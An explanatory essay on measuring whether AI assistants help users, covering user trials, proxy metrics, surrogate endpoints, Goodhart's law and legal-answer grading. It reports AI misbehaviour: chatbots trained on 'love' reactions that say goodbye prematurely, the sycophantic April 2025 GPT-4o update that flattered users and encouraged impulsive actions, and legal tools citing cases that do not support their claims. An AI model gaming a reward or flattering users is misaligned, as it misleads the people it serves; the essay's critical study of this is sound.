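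| Participant chooses the right service | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% |

The control group chose the right service about as often as the people with a chatbot, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. Choosing the right service matters more to a patient, so the fairest reading is that the chatbots gave no measurable benefit, even though they had much more medical knowledge than the participants.

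Communication failed in both directions. People often left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two participants described a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

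People also had trouble using what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

Two cheaper tests, medical exam questions and simulated patients, would not have predicted this result. The models often scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which participants using the models scored below 20%. Simulated patients also did better than the human participants.

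A survey would have been misleading too. Participants who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they were more likely to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

The trial has two important limits. Participants acted out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might panic. The researchers also collected the data between August and October 2024, using models from that year. Today's models are far more capable, and one that asked about the missing symptoms could fix much of the first breakdown. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether their users would do better.

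### ChatBench

Users gained much more in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). The researchers took 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, and recruited 650 people for the main study. Participants answered some questions alone and others after talking to GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

These are the accuracies when participants could go straight to the chatbot:

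| Subject | Person alone (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o alone | Together | Person alone (Llama group) | Llama alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary maths | 78% | 99% | 92% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| High school maths | 41% | 85% | 70% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | 28% | 73% | 52% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

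In maths and physics, people using GPT-4o got 53% to 69% of the improvement they would have had by letting the model answer alone. In moral scenarios, people using Llama did far better than Llama alone, because they often ignored its mistakes.

When participants answered a question alone first and then with a chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If those rates held for everyone, using a chatbot would reduce accuracy for anyone who was right more than about 84% of the time alone and improve it for everyone below that level. An HR specialist might therefore become less accurate by using an assistant that helps most employees.

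Results on individual questions were hard to predict, which the averages don't show. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. If people had passed on what the model said, the correlation would have been at least 0.88. Adding people's accuracy without the model as a second predictor raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63, which leaves at least 60% of the variation unexplained.

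The gap between models also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone, but by only 9 when people went straight to the chatbot and by 5 when they tried the question themselves first. A company that chose the more expensive model because of the benchmark could be paying for a difference its users would barely notice.

Much of the loss came from how people asked their questions. GPT-4o got some questions right every time when tested alone. When a participant got one of these wrong, GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of the conversations. People often asked a related question that left out something essential. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to simulate someone who has a question in mind but not in writing. The loss would probably be smaller for someone who could copy the question from her screen.

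The difference between the two studies comes partly from what people had without the chatbot. People working alone in Chang and colleagues' study had no outside help, while the medical control group could use the internet. A chatbot can be much better than guessing but no better than a good website. HR should therefore compare the leave assistant with what employees do now, such as searching the handbook or asking a colleague.

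### Developers who felt faster

People can misjudge how much AI tools help them, even in work they know well. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, studied 16 experienced developers. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, they completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools, mostly a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

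Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, so a satisfaction survey would have indicated success. If a task took 100 minutes without AI, it took about 119 with it, and the developer would have guessed about 80.

That result is now out of date. METR (2026) started a second study in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first study took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

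METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so those who expected the most from it tended to stay out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Time was also harder to measure because people worked on something else while an agent was running.

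Refusing to work without a tool shows that people value it highly, but not how much time it saves. The developers in the first study also liked their tools and were wrong about their effect on speed. But they may have valued something other than speed. Some participants in the second study said that the quality of the finished code differed with AI, or that they took on different kinds of task, and measuring completion time doesn't capture either difference.

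### Choosing an instrument

The choice depends mainly on how much harm a bad reply can do, how many people use the system, and how soon anyone can know whether it helped.

| Situation | Main instrument | Useful addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low stakes, many users, outcome known within days | An A/B test that counts who still needs HR | Thumbs-down conversations, to find causes |
| Low stakes, few users | Think-aloud sessions, and a follow-up question to everyone | Reading all the conversations |
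| High stakes, outcome known soon | A trial against people's usual source of help, before release | Checks on real outcomes after release |
| High stakes, outcome known months later | A trial with invented cases whose answers experts have settled | Following a sample of real cases to the end |
| Several good answers that differ in style | Preference votes from the product's own users | Results by group, to show differing tastes |

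The number of users limits what a trial can detect. Suppose 80% of employees currently get what they need. HR would need about 900 people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85%, or about 200 on each to detect a rise to 90%. A company with 300 employees can't reliably detect either improvement by asking each person one question, so it will learn more from watching a few of them closely.

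A trial needn't be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total, though they also needed seven doctors and a platform to run the trial. HR could write ten questions about leave that have settled answers, then ask half of a group of volunteers to answer them using the assistant and the other half using the handbook.

When an outcome takes months to appear, HR can keep a random sample of December's carry-over conversations and check the leave records in April to see who lost days. It should also run any comparison with the old way of working before the launch, because once employees are used to the assistant, many may refuse to work without it.

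## Checking whether a proxy predicts user experience

HR can check a quick proxy score, such as retrieval quality, against the trials it runs with employees. For each release, the team records the change in the proxy and the change in the share of employees who got what they needed.

Here are six made-up releases, with both changes in percentage points:

| Release | What the developers changed | Right passage retrieved | Employees who succeeded |
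| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | New search index | +6 | +3 |
| 2 | Synonyms in the search | +2 | +1 |
| 3 | Wider search and longer replies | +10 | −4 |
| 4 | Cheaper search model | −3 | −2 |
| 5 | Reranker | +4 | +2 |
| 6 | Shorter handbook passages | +1 | −1 |

The team can compare the two columns by direction, size and ranking. The columns moved in the same direction in four of the six releases. In releases 1, 2 and 5, every two points of retrieval came with one point of success, so the team might have expected release 3 to add five points of success, but success fell by four. Release 3 ranks first of the six on retrieval but last on employee success. The rank correlation is 0.14 across all six releases and 1 without release 3.

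A proxy needs to predict different things for different decisions. A team deciding whether to release a version needs it to predict whether user experience will improve or get worse. A team choosing among several candidates needs it to rank them correctly, and a team deciding whether a better search engine is worth its price needs it to predict the size of the improvement.

### Better retrieval, worse results

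Suppose that before release 3, the assistant retrieved the right passage 80% of the time, and employees then succeeded 70% of the time. After it, the assistant retrieved the right passage 90% of the time, but the replies were longer and employees succeeded only 60% of the time. Without the right passage, 20% succeeded in both versions. Overall success was

Before: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

After: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

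If the replies had stayed the same, success would have risen to 65%. The better search therefore raised success by five percentage points, and the longer replies lowered it by nine.

Retrieval still predicts success well within each version. Employees were at least three times as likely to succeed when the assistant found the right passage. Someone who studied a few hundred conversations from either version would see this correlation and might wrongly conclude that the version with better retrieval must be better for employees.

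The drop would also be hard to notice. HR would need about 2,400 employees on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 56%.

### Questions, systems and changes

A proxy can predict results across questions, across systems or across changes to one system, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

One test is whether the assistant does better on questions where its retrieval score is higher, though Brabant warned that such a correlation may only reflect that some questions are easy. A second is whether the proxy ranks several products in the same order as their users would. Release decisions depend on a third test, which is whether users' experience also improves when the proxy rises after a release.

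In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) of Spotify proves that a proxy can fully account for the effect of every change on individual users' results even when changes in its average do not predict whether users will gain or lose. The reverse is also possible. Schultzberg then constructs two groups of changes in which the proxy predicts nothing within either group, yet the squared correlation is 0.81 when the groups are combined. This could happen if one group consisted of new models, which raised both the score and user success a lot, and the other of small prompt edits, which barely affected either. The combined correlation would not help a team choose between prompt edits.

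Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising*, tested a proxy in two of these ways at Snap. A language model judged how relevant advertised products were to each user. The resulting score ranked six methods of finding products in an order consistent with later purchases, which is evidence across systems. It also moved in the same direction as clicks and purchases in four A/B tests, which is evidence across changes, although random guessing would get all four directions right one time in sixteen.

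### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. A trial that measures how long patients live can take many years, so researchers often measure something earlier, such as whether a tumour has grown. They call this a *surrogate endpoint*.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. As *Informed decision‐making* recounts, a test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the true endpoint. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four conditions:

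- The treatment affects the true endpoint.
- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The true endpoint depends on the surrogate.
- Once the surrogate is known, the treatment makes no further difference to the true endpoint.

Release 3 meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth. When the assistant found the right passage, 70% of employees succeeded with the old version and 60% with the new one, so the version still affected success. Few real surrogates could meet the fourth condition exactly, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard".

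Release 3 is an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which better surrogate values go with better outcomes, but a treatment that improves the surrogate makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Patients with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, and the drug won approval. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

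They give three ways in which this can happen, and all of them could affect the leave assistant:

- The treatment has a second effect that works against the first, as the longer replies did.
- Something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Simple questions are easier to search for, and their answers are easier to understand.
- The treatment improves the surrogate for some people and the outcome for others. A new search might mostly help with questions from HR-savvy managers, who would have found the answer anyway.

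In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) add that people act on the surrogate, which they consider arguably the most important cause. Doctors may give stronger follow-up treatment to patients whose tumours respond badly, and so reduce the difference in survival. Similarly, if the assistant passes employees to HR whenever its search finds nothing, a version with worse search might help just as many people but create more work for HR.

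The main example is breast cancer treated with drugs before surgery. Patients with no cancer left in the removed tissue had a 56% lower rate of relapse or similar events at any given time than other patients. But across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no cancer left explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on later events (95% confidence interval 0% to 25%). Doctors can use this surrogate to judge a patient's prospects, but it is a poor way to choose between treatments.

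Other surrogates do much better. In one type of early breast cancer, treatments' effects on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in their effects on overall survival. Using this surrogate instead of overall survival could halve the length of a trial.

A good surrogate can also stop working. In an analysis of 10 trials in advanced bowel cancer, treatments' effects on the time before the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in their effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, they explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to better treatments for patients whose disease has worsened. The same could happen to a retrieval score if a new model becomes good at noticing a wrong passage and searching again.

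### Noise and biased judges

Sampling error makes a real relationship between proxy and outcome look weaker than it is. If R² is the true squared correlation between the two sets of changes, the one a team observes will tend towards

κₛ × κᵧ × R²

where κₛ is the share of the variation in measured proxy changes that is real rather than sampling error, and κᵧ is the same share for user results. In Schultzberg's example, these are 0.8 and 0.5, and the true R² is 0.6. The team would see only 0.24 and might discard a useful proxy. If it knows the size of the sampling errors, it can subtract them. In simulations with 200 past changes and a true R² of 0.5, the uncorrected estimate was 0.37 too low on average when error and real variation were equally large, while the corrected one was 0.03 too high.

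An LLM judge can also mislead a team when its error rates differ between two versions. Suppose a release raises the share of acceptable replies from 63% to 65%. The judge passes 5% of unacceptable replies from either version. It passes 90% of acceptable replies from the old version but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because it marks down the new style. The pass rate then falls from 58.55% to 58.30%, although the assistant has improved. Testing more replies would only make the team more confident that the assistant had got worse. To detect this, people need to label a sample of replies from both versions.

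### Predicting experiments at Meta

Meta's *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest comparisons of a proxy with later experiments on a chat assistant. It pairs 489 predictions with results from 27 A/B tests.

Their proxy starts with a classifier that estimates whether a user will start another session within six hours. Each version of the assistant answers the same 4,832 stored prompts, and the classifier scores the answers. A formula fitted to earlier experiments then converts the difference in scores into a predicted change in engagement. The formula has four inputs, including whether the new model is in a higher, lower or equal capability tier. The proxy gives a prediction only if the direction of the change is clear despite the uncertainty in its scoring.

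The researchers fixed the formula and then applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. It achieved an F1 score of 81.1%, against 34.3% for the classifier alone. Splitting the comparisons by tier shows where the improvement came from:

| Comparisons | Proxy | Calls | Correct | Opposite direction | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 between tiers | Classifier alone | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
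| 35 between tiers | Full formula | 33 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| 78 within a tier | Classifier alone | 40 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| 78 within a tier | Full formula | 42 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

(The other calls predicted a change where the experiment found no clear one.)

When the models came from different tiers, the classifier almost always got the direction wrong, and information about the tiers corrected it. Within a tier, the formula made only two more correct calls than the classifier, which could be chance. Meta uses the proxy mainly to choose between stages of a model's training and between sets of instructions, and most of those comparisons are within a tier. The within-tier result of 66.7% is therefore the relevant one. It is well below the headline figure but useful for deciding what to test first.

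The calibrated proxy may still be better than the usual alternatives. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, it had an F1 score of 72.4%, while five other automatic evaluators used in the same programme scored between 0% and 46.7%. Some of the five may not have been designed to predict engagement, but teams were consulting them.

Li and colleagues call their framework layered because it has three requirements. The behaviour the classifier learns to predict must represent the outcome the company wants, the classifier must respond to real differences between versions, and the test prompts and averaging must preserve those differences. A later layer can't correct a mistake in an earlier one.

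Whether a user returns within six hours is a doubtful measure of user benefit. An employee who returns because the first reply confused her counts as a success. Li and colleagues acknowledge that "engagement is not user welfare" and say the proxy should not determine launch decisions. They made each prediction before its experiment began, but chose how to analyse the results, including the split by tier, after seeing them.

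### The same model in a different product

Testing a model alone can't measure the effects of the product around it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. When Microsoft replaced only the model, users dismissed 12.2% more suggestions. When it introduced the same model together with changes to the editor, users dismissed 10.1% fewer, although that result was not significant after correction for testing several metrics. One of the changes stopped the editor from repeating suggestions that the user had ignored.

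The team also compared its offline benchmarks with A/B tests of 20 candidate models. None of the correlations it shows was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks, because the team analysed two phases of development separately, with at most ten experiments in each, and a correlation across ten experiments has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant even without a correction. But a large company with 20 completed A/B tests still couldn't establish that its benchmarks predicted the results, and few teams have that many tests.

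### Training on "love" reactions

Everything so far concerns proxies that teams only observe. The relationship can change once developers train a model to raise the proxy.

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, though only about one reply in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict these "love" reactions. For each of ten versions of the chatbot, they averaged the model's predictions over replies to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the averages with the change in love reactions in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is high.

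None of those ten versions had been trained to attract hearts. Han and colleagues then trained two that were, giving the prediction a small weight in one and a larger weight in the other:

| | Baseline | Small weight | Larger weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

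People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user had not finished. Both trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A leave assistant with these habits might say a cheerful goodbye to the employee asking about his grandmother, instead of asking who had raised him.

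The prediction model still correctly predicted whether love reactions would rise or fall, but the assumption that more love reactions meant a better chatbot failed. Han and colleagues had chosen love reactions partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in the second week. This correlation across users doesn't show that persuading the same users to give more love reactions would make them stay. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, produced by a model trained on expert preferences, so the 16% drop doesn't measure how much less help people received. The 28% increase in love reactions is small in absolute terms, at about 28 extra per 100,000 replies.

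*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer record from another Meta product, in which people chat with AI characters. The developers trained *reward models* to predict which of two replies people would find more engaging, used those models to train the chatbot, and checked each new version in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement.

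Version 12 was the exception. The reward model for user conversations gave its replies a 70.7% win rate over the previous version's, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But in the A/B test, active users engaged 2.9% less. A second reward model, for conversations with internal testers, gave version 12 a win rate of only 43.7%, so the two models' results conflicted before the release. The developers now treat such a conflict as a warning and try to keep win rates below 65%. The next three versions did better, but the 65% limit is based on one failure and could easily be too high or too low.

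Their reward models also lost accuracy quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 identified the preferred reply in 60.8% of live conversations from the same period. On three later batches, the last from December, its accuracy was between 50.0% and 51.3%, about the same as guessing.

### Goodhart's law

These failures are examples of *Goodhart's law*, which people usually summarise as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise work by Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways in which this happens:

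- In the *regressional* form, the proxy is the goal plus some error, so the highest score is probably partly luck, as with the best of many leaderboard entries.
- In the *extremal* form, the relationship holds over the usual range and fails beyond it. A reply of 100 words may help more than one of 20, but few employees would finish one of 2,000. Version 12 looks like a case of this, since it scored far above the versions on which its developers had experience.
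- In the *causal* form, the proxy and the goal go together without the proxy causing the goal. Goodbyes came with hearts because good conversations end with goodbyes, but ending a conversation early doesn't make it good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. If informative answers tend to be long, training on length produces longer answers that are no more informative.
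- In the *adversarial* form, someone games the proxy. A supplier who knew HR's test questions could write fixed answers to them.

These two problems need different remedies. Retesting the chosen version on fresh questions corrects for a lucky score, but if the new test also counts hearts, it will not show that people dislike constant goodbyes.

Optimising a proxy too far can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, and prove that which one occurs depends on how common large gaps between the proxy and the goal are. If very large gaps are extremely rare, pushing the proxy higher eventually stops helping. If they are more common (a "long-tailed" distribution), pushing it higher can lead to cases where the proxy is high and the result is terrible. Those cases usually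 don't show up in a team's past data, which is a reason to limit how far it pushes a proxy even when the record looks good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that passed the company's quantitative checks but made the product worse. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

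The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before OpenAI released the model, its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they had not specifically been looking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague warning and released the model.

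The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared, because OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If users reward agreement, training on their clicks makes the model more agreeable, and the model then scores better on a test that counts clicks. The test needed to measure an outcome that was not used in training.

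OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try new versions early.

OpenAI's accounts give some support for vibe checks, but it is limited because they leave out how often testers felt that a model was off when nothing was wrong. If testers raised such concerns about every release, blocking on them would stop all releases. A team could measure how often its testers raise false alarms by recording their warnings and comparing them with what happened later, as it does for any other proxy.

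### Recalibrating or retiring a proxy

A team can combine these lessons into a procedure:

1. Write down the decision the proxy is for, the user outcome it should predict, and the kind of change it covers. HR might use retrieval only for releases that change the search and leave the replies alone. That rule would exclude release 3, and the other five have a perfect rank correlation. But HR would have chosen the rule after seeing the results, so it would have to test it on later releases.
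2. Record both changes and their margins of error for every release, including versions that the proxy rated badly. If the team tests only versions with high scores, it can't learn whether the low scores were right.
3. Fit the relationship on past releases, fix it, and see how well it predicts the next ones.
4. Decide which scores are good or bad enough to act on without an A/B test. In Schultzberg's example of a support agent, a team that accepts a 10% risk of error can release a change if the score rises by at least 2.94 points and drop it if the score falls by at least 3.02. This settles only 20% of changes, and the rest still need an A/B test.
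5. Continue to test a random sample of the changes that the proxy would have approved alone. Otherwise the team stops collecting results for exactly those decisions and can't notice when the relationship fails. Suppose it audits ten releases and investigates if three or more harmed users. If the true rate of harm is still 10%, it will raise a false alarm 7% of the time. If the rate has risen to 30%, it will notice 62% of the time.
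6. Check the relationship early if the model or the users change, if a score goes beyond its past range, if two proxies start to disagree, or if testers dislike a version that scores well.

When a check fails, HR can sensibly look for the cause in the order of the three layers that Li and colleagues describe. It would first ask whether finding the right passage still matters to employees, then whether the score correctly measures this, and then whether the test questions resemble current ones. If the proxy still ranks releases correctly but a one-point gain in retrieval now improves user experience by less, HR can refit the formula. If the proxy often predicts the wrong direction of change, or its link to user experience disappears even after correcting for noise, HR should stop using it to approve releases.

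Some proxies predict user behaviour too poorly to replace an A/B test. Schultzberg tried the method on 183 pairs of news headlines, using a language model's rating of how informative each headline was to predict clicks. The ratings explained about 2% of the variation in effects. To qualify for release without a test, a headline's rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the procedure sent every headline to an A/B test.

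A company with 300 employees has too few users to run most of these checks. It can still use retrieval scores to find out why a particular reply failed, because that doesn't require the scores to predict whether the next release will help users.

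## Defining correct answers in legal work

HR can check a proxy against results only if people can tell a good result from a bad one. Lawyers often can't agree on whether a result was good, even long afterwards. But a legal answer usually makes several claims, and lawyers tend to disagree about only some of them.

### One contract question

Suppose the company buys the search component of its leave assistant from a supplier. In February the search starts returning last year's handbook, and the assistant gives eleven employees the wrong deadline for carrying over leave. The contract lets the company terminate for a "material breach" that the supplier fails to remedy within 14 days of written notice. The supplier received the notice on 3 March and fixed the search on 19 March. The company's lawyer asks an AI research tool whether the company may terminate.

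| Part of the reply | Example | Can a tester mark it right or wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citation | A court decision on what "material" means | Yes. The decision exists or it doesn't, and a lawyer can read whether it supports the claim |
| What the rule says | The supplier had 14 days from the notice | Yes, unless the clause is badly drafted |
| Applying the time limit | The repair took 16 days, so it came too late | Yes |
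| Applying the word "material" | Eleven wrong deadlines were a material breach | Often not. Lawyers could defend either answer |
| Advice | Threaten to terminate, and negotiate a refund | No. It depends on what the company wants |

If the reference answer is "yes, terminate", a grader using only that label would fail a reply that argues well that the breach wasn't material, even if all its citations and dates were correct.

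Scoring each part separately can penalise a sound answer that stops early. A lawyer who thinks the breach wasn't material can stop there, because the 14 days then don't matter. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade written legal answers, works through a similar case. If the first step is worth four points and the second six, the lawyer's answer gets 4 out of 10. Rescaling the score to 4 out of 4 gives full marks for less work. The simplest fix is to ask for both steps, as some German law exams do: "If the breach was material, did the supplier remedy it in time?"

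### Citations that don't support the claim

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial research tools that answer from legal databases (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad.

Magesh and colleagues judged each reply on correctness and groundedness. A reply is *correct* if it is accurate and relevant. A correct reply is *grounded* if its citations support its main claims, *misgrounded* if it cites sources that don't, and *ungrounded* if it cites none. For example, a reply that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would be correct but misgrounded if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted wrong and misgrounded replies as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded replies as incomplete.

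| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | More than 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at about the same rate overall, but that rate doesn't show how safe their complete answers were. Ask Practical Law AI seldom gave a complete answer, and about half of those it gave were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

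LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was true in the sense that the links led to real documents. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also meet that standard. Real cases with false descriptions can do more harm than invented ones because they are harder to spot. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule to the Supreme Court when the Court had held the opposite, and a lawyer would have had to read the decision to notice.

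Even these labels involved some judgement. A fourth labeller, who worked only from the written criteria, agreed with the first labellers on 85.4% of a sample of 48 replies. The error rates describe tools from 2024 and are out of date, but the distinction between a wrong answer and a misgrounded one still applies.

### Questions chosen because lawyers agree

Early legal benchmarks mostly used fixed answers. According to *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), LegalBench (2023) gathered legal reasoning tasks from many contributors and scored responses against labels or reference answers. Such tests are easy to score but may miss much of what legal work involves. Nagl cites an experiment in which GPT-4 assistance raised law students' performance by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but did not improve it on essays.

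Newer benchmarks ask for written answers. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, built from 413 questions of US law. Practising lawyers spent about four hours on each question, writing the question itself, a reference answer and a list of criteria. A reply passes only if it meets every criterion and its citations pass a check. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions, although it earned 85.4% of the available points. Across all models, 4.3% of replies met every criterion but failed because of a bad citation.

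The lawyers kept a question only if its answer was objective enough for them to agree on, but they still disagreed about whether replies met the criteria. Three lawyers marked 341 criteria, and any two of them agreed 83.4% of the time, which means they split two to one on about a quarter of the criteria. Drozdov and colleagues report that their LLM judge did better than this human baseline because it matched the majority on 87.4%. But the lawyers' agreement rate implies that each lawyer matched the majority about 92% of the time, partly because each lawyer's own vote counted toward that majority. The judge may well be good enough, but the comparison doesn't show that it is better than a lawyer.

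Models had a pass rate of 20.4% on questions that required them to reconcile conflicting statutes and decisions, and 29.9% on the others. Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge that their method excludes strategy, client counselling, negotiation and drafting choices with no single correct answer. The question about the supplier's 14 days would fit such a benchmark, but the question of whether the breach was material probably wouldn't.

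### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether disputed legal questions have right answers. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legal rules have an *open texture*, meaning that their general words have a core of clear cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones. A rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers a family car, but it is less clear whether it covers an ambulance. Hart thought no drafting could remove such doubts, because lawmakers can't foresee every situation and haven't decided what they want in the ones they didn't foresee. In his view, a judge has to choose in doubtful cases. Reasons can guide the choice, but two judges may decide differently without either making a legal mistake.

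Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) and *Law's Empire* (1986) that one side in a hard case is entitled to win even if lawyers never agree which. He held that the law includes principles as well as rules, and that principles still bind a judge when the rules are unclear. One of his examples was an 1889 New York case in which a man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the will. The statute on wills did not exclude him, but the court did, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin compared judges to novelists who each add a chapter to a shared book. A judge should look for the reading that fits the earlier decisions and shows them in their best moral light. Dworkin imagined a judge with unlimited ability, Hercules, who could find that reading even in a hard case.

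Hart answered in a postscript published in 1994, after his death. He accepted that judges use principles, but thought that principles can also conflict or fail to cover a case, leaving the judge to choose. Other critics objected that two judges as able as Hercules, but with different moral convictions, would find different "best" readings. Dworkin responded that a claim can be true even if nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction. I don't see how a test set could settle this dispute, but each position suggests a different way to build one.

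For Hart, the supplier's 14 days belong to the core and get one label. Whether eleven wrong deadlines are "material" falls in the penumbra, so the label should be the range of defensible answers, and a reply that presents one of them as certain should lose marks. For Dworkin, the question has one right label, but most lawyers may have missed it. The tester should therefore grade how well the reasoning fits the earlier decisions and the principles behind them, and a minority answer may deserve the highest mark. Legal realists, who hold that judges also decide on moral, ideological and policy grounds, could ask the tool how likely a court is to find the breach material, and score the forecast.

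Under German examination law, as Nagl explains, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently with weighty reasons, but a weakly argued solution can earn fewer points. Followers of Hart and Dworkin could both mark this way, although they would disagree about what the marks measure. Automatic graders may struggle to apply this rule. In one German benchmark, an LLM judge given a single reference solution disagreed with people most about presentation and about results that candidates reached by a different route. Nagl found no study that deliberately tested a grader on defensible alternatives.

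### How often lawyers disagree

Law professors disagree widely when grading the same essays. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 US professors graded without a scoring guide, and the reliability of one professor's grade was 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 people graded each script, and the highest and lowest grades differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. A marking scheme reduces the disagreement; in another German exam, the spread was 5.25 points without one and 2.94 with one.

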